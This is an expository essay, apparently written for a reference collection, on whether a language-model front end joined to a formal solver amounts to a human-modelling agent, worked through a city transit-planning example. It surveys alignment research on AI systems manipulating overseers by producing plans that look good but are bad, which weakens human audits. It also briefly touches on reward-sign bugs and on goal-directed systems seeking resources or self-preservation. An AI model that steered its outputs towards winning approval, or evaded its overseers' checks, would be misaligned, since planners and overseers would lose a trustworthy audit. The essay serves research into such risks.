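# Whether a language-model front end and a formal solver together form a human-modeling agent

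## The separated design and the reason for it

In this design, an AI system combines a language-model front end with a formal solver. The front end is a program that has learned from a very large body of human writing. The solver is a program that searches for the best answer, or any valid answer, to a problem in formal notation. Solvers include integer-programming solvers, which choose whole-number values for a set of variables, and theorem provers. The front end turns the user's request into a formal problem, the solver works on it, and the front end explains the result in ordinary language.

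Engineers use this arrangement because a solver accepts only formal problems, which few people can write. Some proposals for safer AI also use it to keep strong optimization, meaning a search through an enormous number of candidates for the one that scores highest, in a component that has no information about people. The other component has knowledge of people but, the proposals assume, does comparatively little searching. Finding a plan that succeeds by misleading someone requires both strong optimization and knowledge of people, and neither component has both.

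The components, however, pass problems and answers back and forth, often many times for one request. Together they may therefore amount to a single system that optimizes strongly using a model of people, which is what the designers wanted to avoid. Few authors have written about that possibility directly. Most of the relevant argument comes from a wider debate over whether advanced AI should contain models of people.

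### A city asks for a transit network

The central example in Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) is a single AI system that designs an entire mass transit system for a new city. Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. If a front end and a solver split the work instead, the design process would go roughly as follows.

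The planning office types a request for a network that gets people to work quickly, stays within the budget and does not leave out the poorer districts. The front end writes a query, the formal problem that goes to the solver. A query has variables, constraints and an objective. Here the variables are which streets carry a line and how many vehicles run on each line. The constraints are that the total cost stays within the budget and that every district has a stop within walking distance. The objective is to minimize the total travel time over all the trips the city expects.

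The solver receives only the query, not the conversation, and represents each district as an index in a table. A typical integer-programming solver divides the possible networks into groups, computes a lower bound on the total travel time of any network in each group, and discards a group if its bound is higher than the total for the best network found so far. It can therefore rule out vast numbers of networks without examining them individually. It returns a network, often with a proof that no other network within the constraints has a lower total travel time.

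The front end then describes the network to the planners, with reasons and perhaps a map. They object that the hospital has lost its direct bus and that the council will never vote for that. The front end adds a constraint and sends a second query, and the solver returns a second network. One query and its answer make a round. The front end, the solver and the rule for passing queries and answers between them make up the loop. The solver can start every round from nothing, but the front end carries over the whole conversation, including what the planners disliked.

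A human model is any representation, explicit or implicit, that predicts what people want, believe, approve or do. A language model that can predict how a planning office will react to a map has a human model. A component is human-blind if it contains no human model in its code, training data or weights (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network). The integer-programming solver is human-blind, even though the table of expected trips in the query contains some information about how the city's residents live.

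### Why keep people out of the optimizer

Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is how anyone would check the result. Suppose engineers test the system on invented data for an imaginary city, then on stranger data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking network, with arguments and metrics in its favour. Whether the real city should then build what the system proposes for it depends heavily, in their view, on whether the system models people.

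They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures by which people judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal after a limited look. A human model captures the procedures. A system that has one can win approval with a good network, or with a network that planners will mistake for a good one, and the inspection cannot easily separate these cases because it consists of the planners' own judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant put the point informally, in terms of conditioning on a design's looking good. Bayes' rule makes it explicit. Let G stand for "the network is good" and L for "the network looks good to the planners". After the inspection the planners have observed L, and the chance they care about is

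P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

The important term is P(L | not G), the probability that a bad network looks good. If the search selects networks by travel time and cost, a bad network looks good only by luck, so the term stays small. If the search favours whatever planners are likely to approve, the term rises towards one. If it equals P(L | G), the formula reduces to P(G), and the planners' approval is no evidence that the network is good. How far the term rises depends on how much easier it is to design a bad network that looks good than to design a good one.

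The city loses what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit, which checks an output by a standard the system did not use to produce it. Human modelling weakens the audit because it raises the statistical dependence (the mutual information) between the outputs and the human judgement used to inspect them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test from past papers, so that a rising score becomes weaker evidence that the student knows the subject. A human-blind system still has a weaker form of the problem, because engineers who reject and rebuild flawed versions also select for designs whose flaws they miss.

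All of this is a thought experiment, and its strength depends on the task. If a city can time journeys in a traffic simulator that was not used in the design, it has a check that a model of the planners cannot easily undermine. But it has no comparable check on whether the network will make the place pleasant to live in.

Bugs are a separate reason for this design. Even researchers with a correct theory of safe AI may implement it wrongly, so Kumar and Garrabrant want the designs that an error might produce to be safe too. An error changes how a system's behaviour depends on its information, and they expect the worst results when that information concerns human preferences. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in 2019 while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A coding change reversed the sign of the reward, and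 because the same bug reversed a second term, the model kept writing fluent text. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit passages very low, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The same error in the transit solver's objective would yield the slowest network that the constraints allow, which is useless and easy to spot.

Giving a powerful system an accurate account of its owners' values also creates a risk of threats. If the system acts to satisfy those values, an outsider can gain by threatening them. Poor security is enough for this to happen, even if the objective is correct.

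The risk of manipulation is the reason that bears most directly on the loop. Hiding an activity from overseers, or persuading them to accept it, is much easier with a good psychological model of them that predicts which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. This is the basis for the essay's most quoted claim, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." The claim needs the word "accurate", which Kumar and Garrabrant add in their next sentence. A regression that forecasts how many passengers will board at each stop predicts human behaviour but is far from manipulation, while a model that forecasts which argument will persuade a particular councillor is much closer.

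The essay gives two more reasons, which both depend on a model of people being detailed enough to resemble a person. Such a model might have experiences that matter morally, and a system that predicts goal-seeking beings might come to contain goal-seeking parts. The essay describes the added risk from such parts as small. Neither reason has much bearing on a solver that works on tables of streets.

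### Physics, people and the overseer's view

The idea of a capable AI with a restricted grasp of minds predates the 2019 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called it a "behaviorist genie". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the behaviorist kind as designed to avoid modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and the hope is that this would be enough for very important achievements.

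The entry sketches two ways to build one. The more ambitious version can modify itself, and it detects when a problem might become a problem about minds and sends it to the approved models. The other version does not improve itself and runs on known algorithms, and its builders design and limit each of its capabilities. An integer-programming solver is similar to this second version but simpler. According to Arbital, the builders of the second version would still have to prevent it from "spilling over and creating other human models somewhere else". When a solver is joined to a language model, the combined system already includes another human model because its builders added one.

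Yudkowsky's list of hazards and the 2019 essay both concentrate on what a system with a human model might do. Garrabrant later came to think that the strongest reason for avoiding human models concerned what an overseer could see. He explained the change in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He still held that modelling people is close to deceiving them, but he had a clearer notion of "close". He chiefly meant that someone who inspects a system's internals will struggle to tell whether it is modelling people or deceiving them. He also believed that a system that models people is likely to slip into deceiving them.

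Garrabrant compared two lines an overseer might draw. The first separates reasoning about physics from all reasoning about people. He thought researchers might manage to draw it after perhaps twenty years of serious effort, even for a superintelligent system. The second separates legitimate reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning about them, and he saw no hope of drawing it.

The transit case shows why the second line is harder. An inspector who examines the solver finds tables, bounds and discarded groups of networks, so a representation of a planning officer's temper would look out of place. In the front end, the inspector finds predictions of what the officer will understand, resent and accept. The front end needs those predictions to explain the network clearly, and it would need nearly the same ones to persuade the officer to accept a bad network.

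Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee the closer its task comes to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He also argued that a ban on human models would rule out a kind of supervision that might make the system considerably safer. Supervising how an AI reasons, and not only what it concludes, requires feedback on its reasoning, and that feedback carries a good deal of information about people. Garrabrant granted that both approaches have risks, though of different kinds. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may end up with methods that nobody understands.

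A conventional solver avoids most of this dilemma because engineers wrote its search procedure and can read it. A theorem prover that learned its search strategy by trial and error avoids much less of it, since a component can be human-blind without being transparent.

### The cost of a system without human models

Shah's main objection is practical. In a summary of the conversation, included in the comments on Bensinger's page, he wrote that systems that do not model people will struggle with many useful tasks. He thought it much less likely that any plausible path to success involves very little human modelling, and he wanted more work on oversight instead. He still favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. During the conversation he also pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example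 of scientific work that can be done without modelling people.

The objection rests on how much information a useful system needs. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and its users want only a few of them. Each piece of information about what they want narrows the possibilities, and a very useful system needs a great many such pieces. A system that has them all and interprets them correctly understands people well, whether or not anyone intended to give it a human model. Leaving that information out makes the system safer but reduces its usefulness by about as much.

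In the transit case, low total travel time is only a small part of what the city wants. The planning office did not think to specify that the last bus should leave after the hospital's late shift ends, that no stop should be placed where children have to cross a fast road, or that the new line should not run through the cemetery. A solver will meet these requirements if the query includes them. Otherwise it will violate them whenever that reduces total travel time. Somebody who understands people has to supply the missing requirements.

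Kumar and Garrabrant conceded much of this in 2019. They wrote that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that they could hardly see how to automate turning a vague task into a correct specification without modelling people. They also warned that their arguments were not decisive. A commenter on the Arbital entry was more critical and thought people were unlikely to give up so much effectiveness for safety. The commenter also doubted the safety gain, arguing that if an AI becomes dangerous only when it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it, and that fault will probably cause harm in some other way.

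The separated design at least addresses the loss of usefulness, because the front end supplies the knowledge about people that the solver lacks. A language model trained on text about late shifts, school crossings and cemeteries can include them in the query before anyone complains. The city gets the solver's search and the benefit of a human model without the solver itself modeling humans.

### The condition that the front end breaks

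This answer conflicts with a condition in the original argument. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted useful tasks turned into well-specified problems that do not depend on people, and they required that the conversion be done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". A city engineer who writes the query by hand meets the condition, as does a fixed form with blanks for the budget and the list of streets, but a language model does not. Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss a language model in this role. However, a language-model front end is trained on human text, and they remark that an AI trained on human text and video is far more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificially generated environment.

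The condition follows from how the essay framed the choice. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported the essay's conclusion that, to the extent that human modelling is a good idea, designers should do it very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, they should not do it at all. Whether to model people is thus a "configuration bit", a yes-or-no setting to fix early in the design. The separated design sets it to no for one component and yes for the other, and the essay leaves open whether the combined system counts as modelling people.

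Some of the reasons for separation clearly still hold. The solver still has no information about people that a bug could misuse, and an inspector can still follow its search. It is less clear that the audit still works. Suppose the front end predicts that the planners will dislike the first network and keeps rewriting the query until the solver returns one it predicts they will like. The search has then been directed at pleasing the planners, although the solver has received no facts about them. Suppose instead that the planners set the objective themselves and the front end only translates it into notation and reports the answer. If the translation is faithful, the network's low travel time is evidence in its favour, much as it would be without a language model. The two cases have the same components but differ in what directs the search.

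That difference can be called coupling, which means that the queries, or the selection among the answers, direct the solver's search at predicted human responses. Whether the separation fails then depends on whether the loop as a whole contains a human model, strong search, and coupling between them.

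## When several components count as one agent

Describing what the loop does "as a whole" assumes that a language model and a solver can form one system with an aim. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether something is an agent, which roughly means that it produces its outputs for the sake of their effects. Their examples are simulated mice, thermostats, learning algorithms and companies. Nobody devised these tests for a front end and a solver, so any conclusion about the transit system goes beyond the published findings.

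### Agent or device

People explain a falling stone by physics and a chess computer by its goal of winning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called explanation by beliefs and goals the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between mechanical and goal-based explanation into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two hypotheses. If the system is a device, some rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it usually picks the output that best serves some goal. The observer averages over many possible rules to get M_d, the probability of the recorded outputs for a device, and over many possible goals to get M_g, their probability for an agent. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

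P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The experimenters moved a triangle around a small grid that held four coloured balloons and computed this probability for each path. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent at odds of about 900 to 1. Another path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent hypothesis explained this path better than the device hypothesis only if the agent's goal could change.

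The solver scores well on this test. An observer can describe it as an agent in one sentence, by saying that it returns the best solution to whatever problem arrives, whereas describing it as a device requires giving its long and intricate program. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the policy network in DeepMind's go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead. Its weights look arbitrary, but its goal is easy to state. Whether the solver counts as an agent does depend on the observer's prior. A program that tries every network and keeps the best is also short, so an observer who ignores running time has a short device description too. An observer who penalizes running time does not, because that program would never finish. In either case, the only goal the observer could attribute to the solver is to satisfy the query, which does not involve the planners. A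 solver can therefore count as an agent without being dangerous in the way that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

The loop's record is the sequence of queries. Their objectives change from round to round, as the triangle's target did, so the sequence may seem erratic to an observer who considers only formal goals such as travel time and cost. Adding the goal "get a network that the planners will accept" may explain every query, but the test does not supply that goal. Orseau and colleagues also assume that the system is clearly identified from the start, so the observer has to decide beforehand whether to examine the front end, the solver or the loop.

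### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing outputs, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly and block the water would not change if the pipe were wider. One of the paper's objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues is that a comparison based only on actual behaviour can mistake the rock for an agent.

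"Discovering Agents" gives a small example in which a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It steps left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for stepping left. If the experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts stepping left. The mouse counts as an agent because it changes its rule in this way, whether or not it gets the cheese on a particular run.

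A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but not the frozen policy.

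The solver resembles the thermostat. If buses on the real streets run at half the speed the query assumes, the solver still returns the same network, because it receives no information about the real streets. It returns a different network only when somebody corrects the query. On its own, the solver therefore fails the test, but it can pass together with whoever writes its queries. In the loop, the front end writes the queries, so it has the role of the thermostat's designers, except that it can redesign the objective in every round.

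The front end's weights are frozen during a conversation, but its next query depends on the transcript, so it can adjust its queries based on earlier results. The rounds of the loop can serve the same purpose as the repeated trials over which the mouse learns. An engineer could test the transit loop with simulated planners in four steps.

1. **Change the answers.** Keep the planners' messages the same, and alter what the solver returns for the first query, for instance by removing the direct hospital bus. If the second query stays the same, the front end is only translating, and nothing in the loop adapts to the answers.

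2. **Find out what the adaptation serves.** If the second query changes, leave the streets and trips alone and inform the front end that these planners dislike maps with many crossing lines. Then restore their tastes and change the trips, so that different networks are fast. Queries that follow the tastes serve approval, queries that follow the trips serve travel time, and many real systems would probably show some of both.

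3. **Disconnect approval from its effects.** Inform the front end that the city will build whatever the solver returns, regardless of the planners' opinion. If the queries still follow the planners' tastes, the loop pursues approval for its own sake. If they stop, approval was a means of getting a network built.

4. **Disconnect the queries from their effects.** Inform the front end that the solver will return the same network whatever it receives. If the queries still shift with the planners' tastes, the front end is echoing what it heard about them, and the shift is no evidence that it was steering the solver.

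Steps 3 and 4 adapt the paper's criteria for finding an agent's objective. A variable is an objective if the decision still responds to it after the experimenters remove the variable's further effects, but stops responding once the decision itself has no effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and objectives, but they assume that every agent acts optimally in every situation and can respond to each change. A language model may ignore a sentence about crossing lines, so a positive result would be better evidence than a negative one.

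Putting a model of people between the optimizer and the people themselves would not help. Kenton and colleagues examine a recommender system that an earlier proposal had tried to make safe in this way. The system would choose content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the model and therefore the recommendations. On one plausible reading of the design, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way. A front end that learned to predict approval from records of people's reactions could influence them in the same way.

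Another of their examples shows how dividing a system can hide its aim. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward each action would bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Their analysis finds two agents. The actor maximizes the critic's estimate Y, and the critic maximizes −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic aims only to be accurate. An analyst who treats the actor as a mechanism rather than an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Describing the actor and critic more coarsely, as one agent, reveals the incentive to control the reward.

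A solver that optimizes whatever objective it receives is like the actor, and a front end that scores networks by predicted approval is like the critic. The parallel is loose, since the critic learns from real rewards and the front end may receive none. But it undermines one defence of the separated design, that neither component aims to please the planners, because the loop may still have that aim.

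### Degrees of goal-directedness

A yes-or-no verdict suits the mouse better than it suits a loop that half translates and half steers. MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a quantity instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The analyst chooses a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and constructs the policies that reach each possible average score while otherwise being as random as they can be. The measure is how well the best of these policies predicts what the system actually does. For one choice among n options it comes to

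MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[log p_β(a) − log(1/n)], with p_β(a) proportional to exp(β U(a)),

where π is the system's actual policy, the average E is over the actions a that it takes, and β sets how strongly the predicted policy favours high scores. Subtracting log(1/n) gives a random choice a score of zero.

Suppose the front end can send eight possible second queries, only one of which leads to a network that the planners will approve. Let U be 1 for that query and 0 for the rest. A front end that always sends it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it sends it half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven, it scores about 0.6 bits. If the solver always returns the fastest of a billion feasible networks, it scores about 30 bits for travel time, but over many queries it scores almost nothing for approval, because the planners approve its networks only by chance.

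The score also depends on which system the analyst measures. Suppose one feasible network in a thousand would win approval, and the loop reliably returns such a network. The loop's choice of network then scores about 10 bits for approval, a figure that includes the solver's contribution. The front end chose among only eight queries, so its own choice could score at most 3 bits.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also treats agency as a matter of degree, but measures it along four lines: how much of the system's behaviour people leave unspecified, how goal-directed it is, how directly it affects the world, and how long its goals take to achieve. On this account, a system that mainly predicts has little agency, and existing foundation models are not agents. Scaffolding, the code and other methods that structure calls to a model so that it can pursue goals, can make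 the model more agentic. The transit loop has a loosely specified task, but its effect on the city is indirect as long as the planners decide what to build. If the front end could also order the buses, the loop would have considerably more agency with the same weights and solver.

### A predictor and its scaffold

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose separating knowledge from agency. Their "Scientist AI" combines a model of the world with an inference machine that answers questions about it. They also consider how such a system might become an agent anyway. Its predictions could influence events, as an election forecast can change how people vote, and if it imitates human text, it may take on human goals. Their precautions include a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, questions that assume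 the answer will have no effect, and avoiding persistent recurrence inside or outside the system.

The transit loop has external recurrence by design, because the front end carries the conversation from one round to the next.

Jobst Heitzig thinks the worry should be about which forecast a system chooses, not about its influence on people, since they consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, so a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 may come true if the system announces it. If the system picks one, it has decided something about her company on grounds that her question did not supply. He proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

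Something similar happens in the transit case if several networks tie for the lowest total travel time, or if a new line changes where people live and therefore which trips the query should have assumed. The loop then needs a way to choose. A rule written in advance, such as "take the cheapest", leaves the front end nothing to decide. But if the front end chooses the network it predicts the planners will like, that prediction determines the outcome, even though the solver did what the query required.

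In a later version of the programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a Predictor and a Scaffold, and explicitly places any agency the system needs in the Scaffold. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a context and the evidence in a fixed dataset. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers after release. The Scaffold is code that calls the Predictor, perhaps with other tools, and decides what to release. As a guardrail, it withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. The Scaffold's choices must follow explicit criteria that people have audited.

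Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss before training starts, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue, but have not proved, that both numbers are small. They also state that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The paper does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds built around the Predictor, or whether the guarantees hold when several Predictors interact. Even with a single Predictor, many releases that each pass the guardrail could add up to a larger effect, so the designers must check the whole course of deployment separately.

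A human-blind solver's properties do not determine what a front end does with it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the system boundary as relative. The AI system that engineers are checking may be a model alone or a model with its scaffold, and the whole assembly, with the checks around it, can become a component of a larger system.

The analogy between the Predictor and the solver fails in an important respect, because the Predictor models people. Bengio and colleagues want it to predict how others plan and deceive, and rely on it having no stake in the outcome. The solver optimizes, but its safety is supposed to come from not modeling people.

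In Scientist AI, the component with knowledge of people makes no choices, and code that people can audit makes them instead. In the transit loop, the front end has that knowledge and also chooses what the solver will search for. The front end is a language model trained on human text, and the 2026 paper names imitation of human writing as a plausible source of unintended goals. If the front end's predictions of approval determine which query it sends, that choice does not meet the requirement for explicit and audited criteria. A design closer to Scientist AI would have fixed code or people write the query and use the language model only to answer questions.

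### Notebooks, chess engines and companies

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the street, much as another visitor would remember it. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because we would call the same process memory if it took place in his head. Their conditions are that he can always reach the notebook, uses it routinely, and trusts what he reads in it.

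A person with a calculator nearly meets these conditions. The pair can do sums that the person could not do alone, but the aim belongs to the person. If the purpose of the sums changes, the person presses different keys and the calculator works as before. Counting the calculator as part of the agent makes little difference to what the agent pursues.

The boundary matters more with a chess engine, because the engine does nearly all the searching. A player may know that her opponent panics in cramped positions. She rejects the engine's best move, looks at several alternatives, and plays one that is nearly as strong and that this opponent will probably handle badly. Only she has a model of the opponent, but she and the engine together can find a weakness in the opponent's play that she could not have found alone. A front end uses the solver in the same way when it rejects networks until it finds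 one that the planners will not question.

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue against Clark and Chalmers that a thing does not become part of a mental process merely because the process depends on it. This is a serious objection to the claim about Otto's mind, but it has little bearing on the chess player, whose opponent loses the game whether or not the engine is part of the player's mind.

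A company is a closer match for the loop, because no single mind has to hold everything. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on them. They also show why a group's view can differ from its members' views. For example, a bus company might have a policy of opening a new line if and only if there is demand for it and room at the depot. One director believes both conditions are met, another believes there is only demand, and a third believes there is only room. Most directors then believe there is demand and most believe there is room, but most oppose the line. The company cannot adopt all three majority views without contradicting its policy, so it needs a procedure other than a majority vote on each point to settle its view.

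Suppose the company has a planning department that optimizes timetables but knows passengers only as numbers, and a marketing department that understands passengers but optimizes very little. The company can still design a timetable that exploits its passengers' habits, as long as marketing tells planning what to aim for. The transit loop partly meets List and Pettit's conditions. The transcript represents the situation, the objective in each query serves as a motive, and the passing rule turns them into searches. But the loop may lose its aims when the conversation ends, whereas a company keeps its aims when staff leave.

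In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argued that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents and raise similar questions about who is responsible for what they do. The loop makes that question awkward because the solver's makers can point out that their program had no information about the planners, while the front end's makers can say that theirs did very little optimizing.

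### The user inside or outside the boundary

The planners could also count as part of the system, since they read each network, complain about it, and so affect the next query. If they are included, the system certainly models people, because it contains people. But the same is true of an engineer with a pencil, so calling the loop a human-modelling agent would be true but uninformative. Including the planners also makes manipulation difficult to describe, because if the front end misled them, one part of an agent would be misinforming another.

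If the planners are outside the agent, they are part of the environment that the loop affects, and their approval is one of its effects. This boundary is the useful one for safety, because the separated design should protect the planners and relies on their judgement to check the network. Still, adaptation alone does not show that the loop is steering them. If the planners complain about the hospital and the front end adds a hospital constraint, it may only be following an instruction.

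An engineer can test whether the loop or the planners steer the search by removing the planners' messages after the first request. If the front end keeps revising its queries towards networks it expects the planners to like, the loop is steering. If the revisions stop, the planners were probably directing the search, and the loop was more like a calculator. Some systems will fall in between, such as a front end that follows every instruction but fills the gaps with its own guesses about what the planners will like. The answer can also change while the components stay the same, since a front end that stops after one query today may run unattended for fifty rounds under a new passing rule.

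### Whether the boundary is only a matter of description

Several papers give reason to doubt that agency is independent of how an observer describes a system. Orseau and colleagues say that their probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Kenton and colleagues accept both the two-agent and the one-agent description of the actor and critic. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes Dennett's stance to imply, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only facts about how well that description models it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott's definition and recommends that researchers study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations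 of interacting systems. If these doubts are justified, whether the loop is one agent may depend only on where we choose to draw its boundary.

The sceptic may be right about the word "agent", but the hazard in the transit case can be described without it. A test would change only what the planners would approve after their inspection, and hold constant everything that makes a network good or bad for the city's residents. If the network the loop returns changes to follow the planners' approval, and the search is strong enough to find bad networks that look good, that approval loses most of its value as an audit. This holds whether an observer sees the system as one agent, two agents or a collection of programs.

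Someone must still judge which facts, other than the planners' approval, make a network good. But people who disagree about agency can agree on the list of facts before the experiment and then observe the same result.

The reply does not cover every danger that people associate with agents. Kenton and colleagues want a theory of agency partly because goal-directed systems may seek resources or try to preserve themselves, whatever their goals. That argument does require persistent goals, so it applies little to a loop that ends when the planners accept a network, and more to one that keeps its transcript for years and redesigns the network every month.

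## What it means for the combined system to model people

The danger Kumar and Garrabrant described requires a human model as well as an aim, and "the loop models people" can mean at least four things. A component can store a human model, as a language model does in its weights. It can receive numbers that someone derived from a human model, such as a passenger forecast. Its behaviour can reveal something about people to an observer. And it can use information about people to choose its outputs.

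| Condition | Front end | Solver | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a human model | Yes, in its weights | No | Yes, because it includes the front end |
| Receives numbers derived from one | Sometimes, if the city supplies a forecast | Yes, in most transit queries | Yes |
| Carries information about people in its behaviour | Yes | Yes, if the query does | Yes |
| Uses information about people to choose outputs | Yes, at least to interpret requests | Only as quantities in a sum | Depends on what directs the search |

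The solver would return the same routes if the 400 daily trips between two districts were parcels, so it does not use the trip table as information about people. It cannot predict what a passenger will do when a bus is late. The front end needs its human model even for plain translation, because it has to work out what the planners mean by "the poorer districts".

### Measuring information about people

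Researchers usually discuss the third condition in terms of mutual information, the quantity behind Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits. The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits of uncertainty about one that an observer removes by learning the other. For variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If the variables are independent, the fraction always equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the sum.

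Suppose that a planning office prefers either direct routes or tidy maps, with equal probability, and that the loop returns either a direct network or a tidy one. If the network matches the office's taste 90% of the time, each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.45 and each of the two mismatched pairs has probability 0.05. Each taste and each network has probability 0.5 on its own, so the sum is

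2 × 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A perfect match would give 1 bit, and a network chosen by coin toss would give 0.

The figure of 0.53 bits is consistent with several explanations of the match. The front end may have predicted the office's taste and catered to it, or the planners may have stated their taste in the request. The city's geography may also have shaped both the planners' taste and the routes. In a city with one long valley, direct routes may be fastest and the planners may have grown fond of them, so a solver that only minimizes travel time would match their taste without any information about it. Mutual information can therefore show that behaviour carries information about people, but not that the system uses that information.

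*How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an informal account of a mathematical result, gives the example of a mouse that always chews into the yellow box and ignores the blue one. An observer who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow box. The result concerns an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and follows the best fixed rule for collecting a reward that depends on the state. If the observer initially knows nothing about how the environment works, the rule supplies n log₂ m bits of information about it, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A complete description of the environment would take infinitely many bits, because its probabilities are real numbers. The essay concedes that this is far from showing that the agent has anything that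 deserves the name "world model".

By the data-processing inequality, the network a solver produces cannot carry more information about the planners than the query does, provided the solver has no other source of information about them. This limit is less reassuring than it seems, because it restricts information but not search. A front end might send one of two objectives, depending on which taste it predicts. That choice conveys at most one bit about taste, but the solver may then search billions of networks for the one that suits that taste best.

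### What the task and the feedback bring in

In their 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah discussed where a system's information about people comes from. Their main example was iterated distillation and amplification, a training method in which people break hard questions into easier ones, AI assistants help with those, and a new model learns to produce the combined answers. Shah wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system models humans with a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's position depends mainly on what its builders want it to do, and much less on the source of its training feedback, so a system for physics would stay low even if people trained it.

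Garrabrant objected that people who train a system in this way also oversee it, and that their oversight brings in much of what is distinctive about people even if the task does not. Shah agreed that feedback on the reasoning process brings in information about people, unless there is some correct way to judge reasoning that does not depend on them, whereas feedback on results alone can be fairly independent of humans. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but stressed that he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, which has to understand customers anyway, he put the increase at about 1%. Garrabrant agreed that the mutual information would hardly change in the sales case, but thought that process feedback might still move the system closer to manipulation. At the end, Shah said he had begun with a stronger claim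 because he had not appreciated the point about process feedback.

Both ideas come from discussions of training, but they also apply to the combined system in use. The request "find the network with the lowest total travel time" would put the system low on Shah's scale, while "find a network that the council will vote for" would put it high, even with the same solver. Planners also give both types of feedback. "The total is over budget" is about a result, while "you should have asked the hospital before you moved its stop" is about how the system works and reveals more about the planners.

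### What a specification gives away

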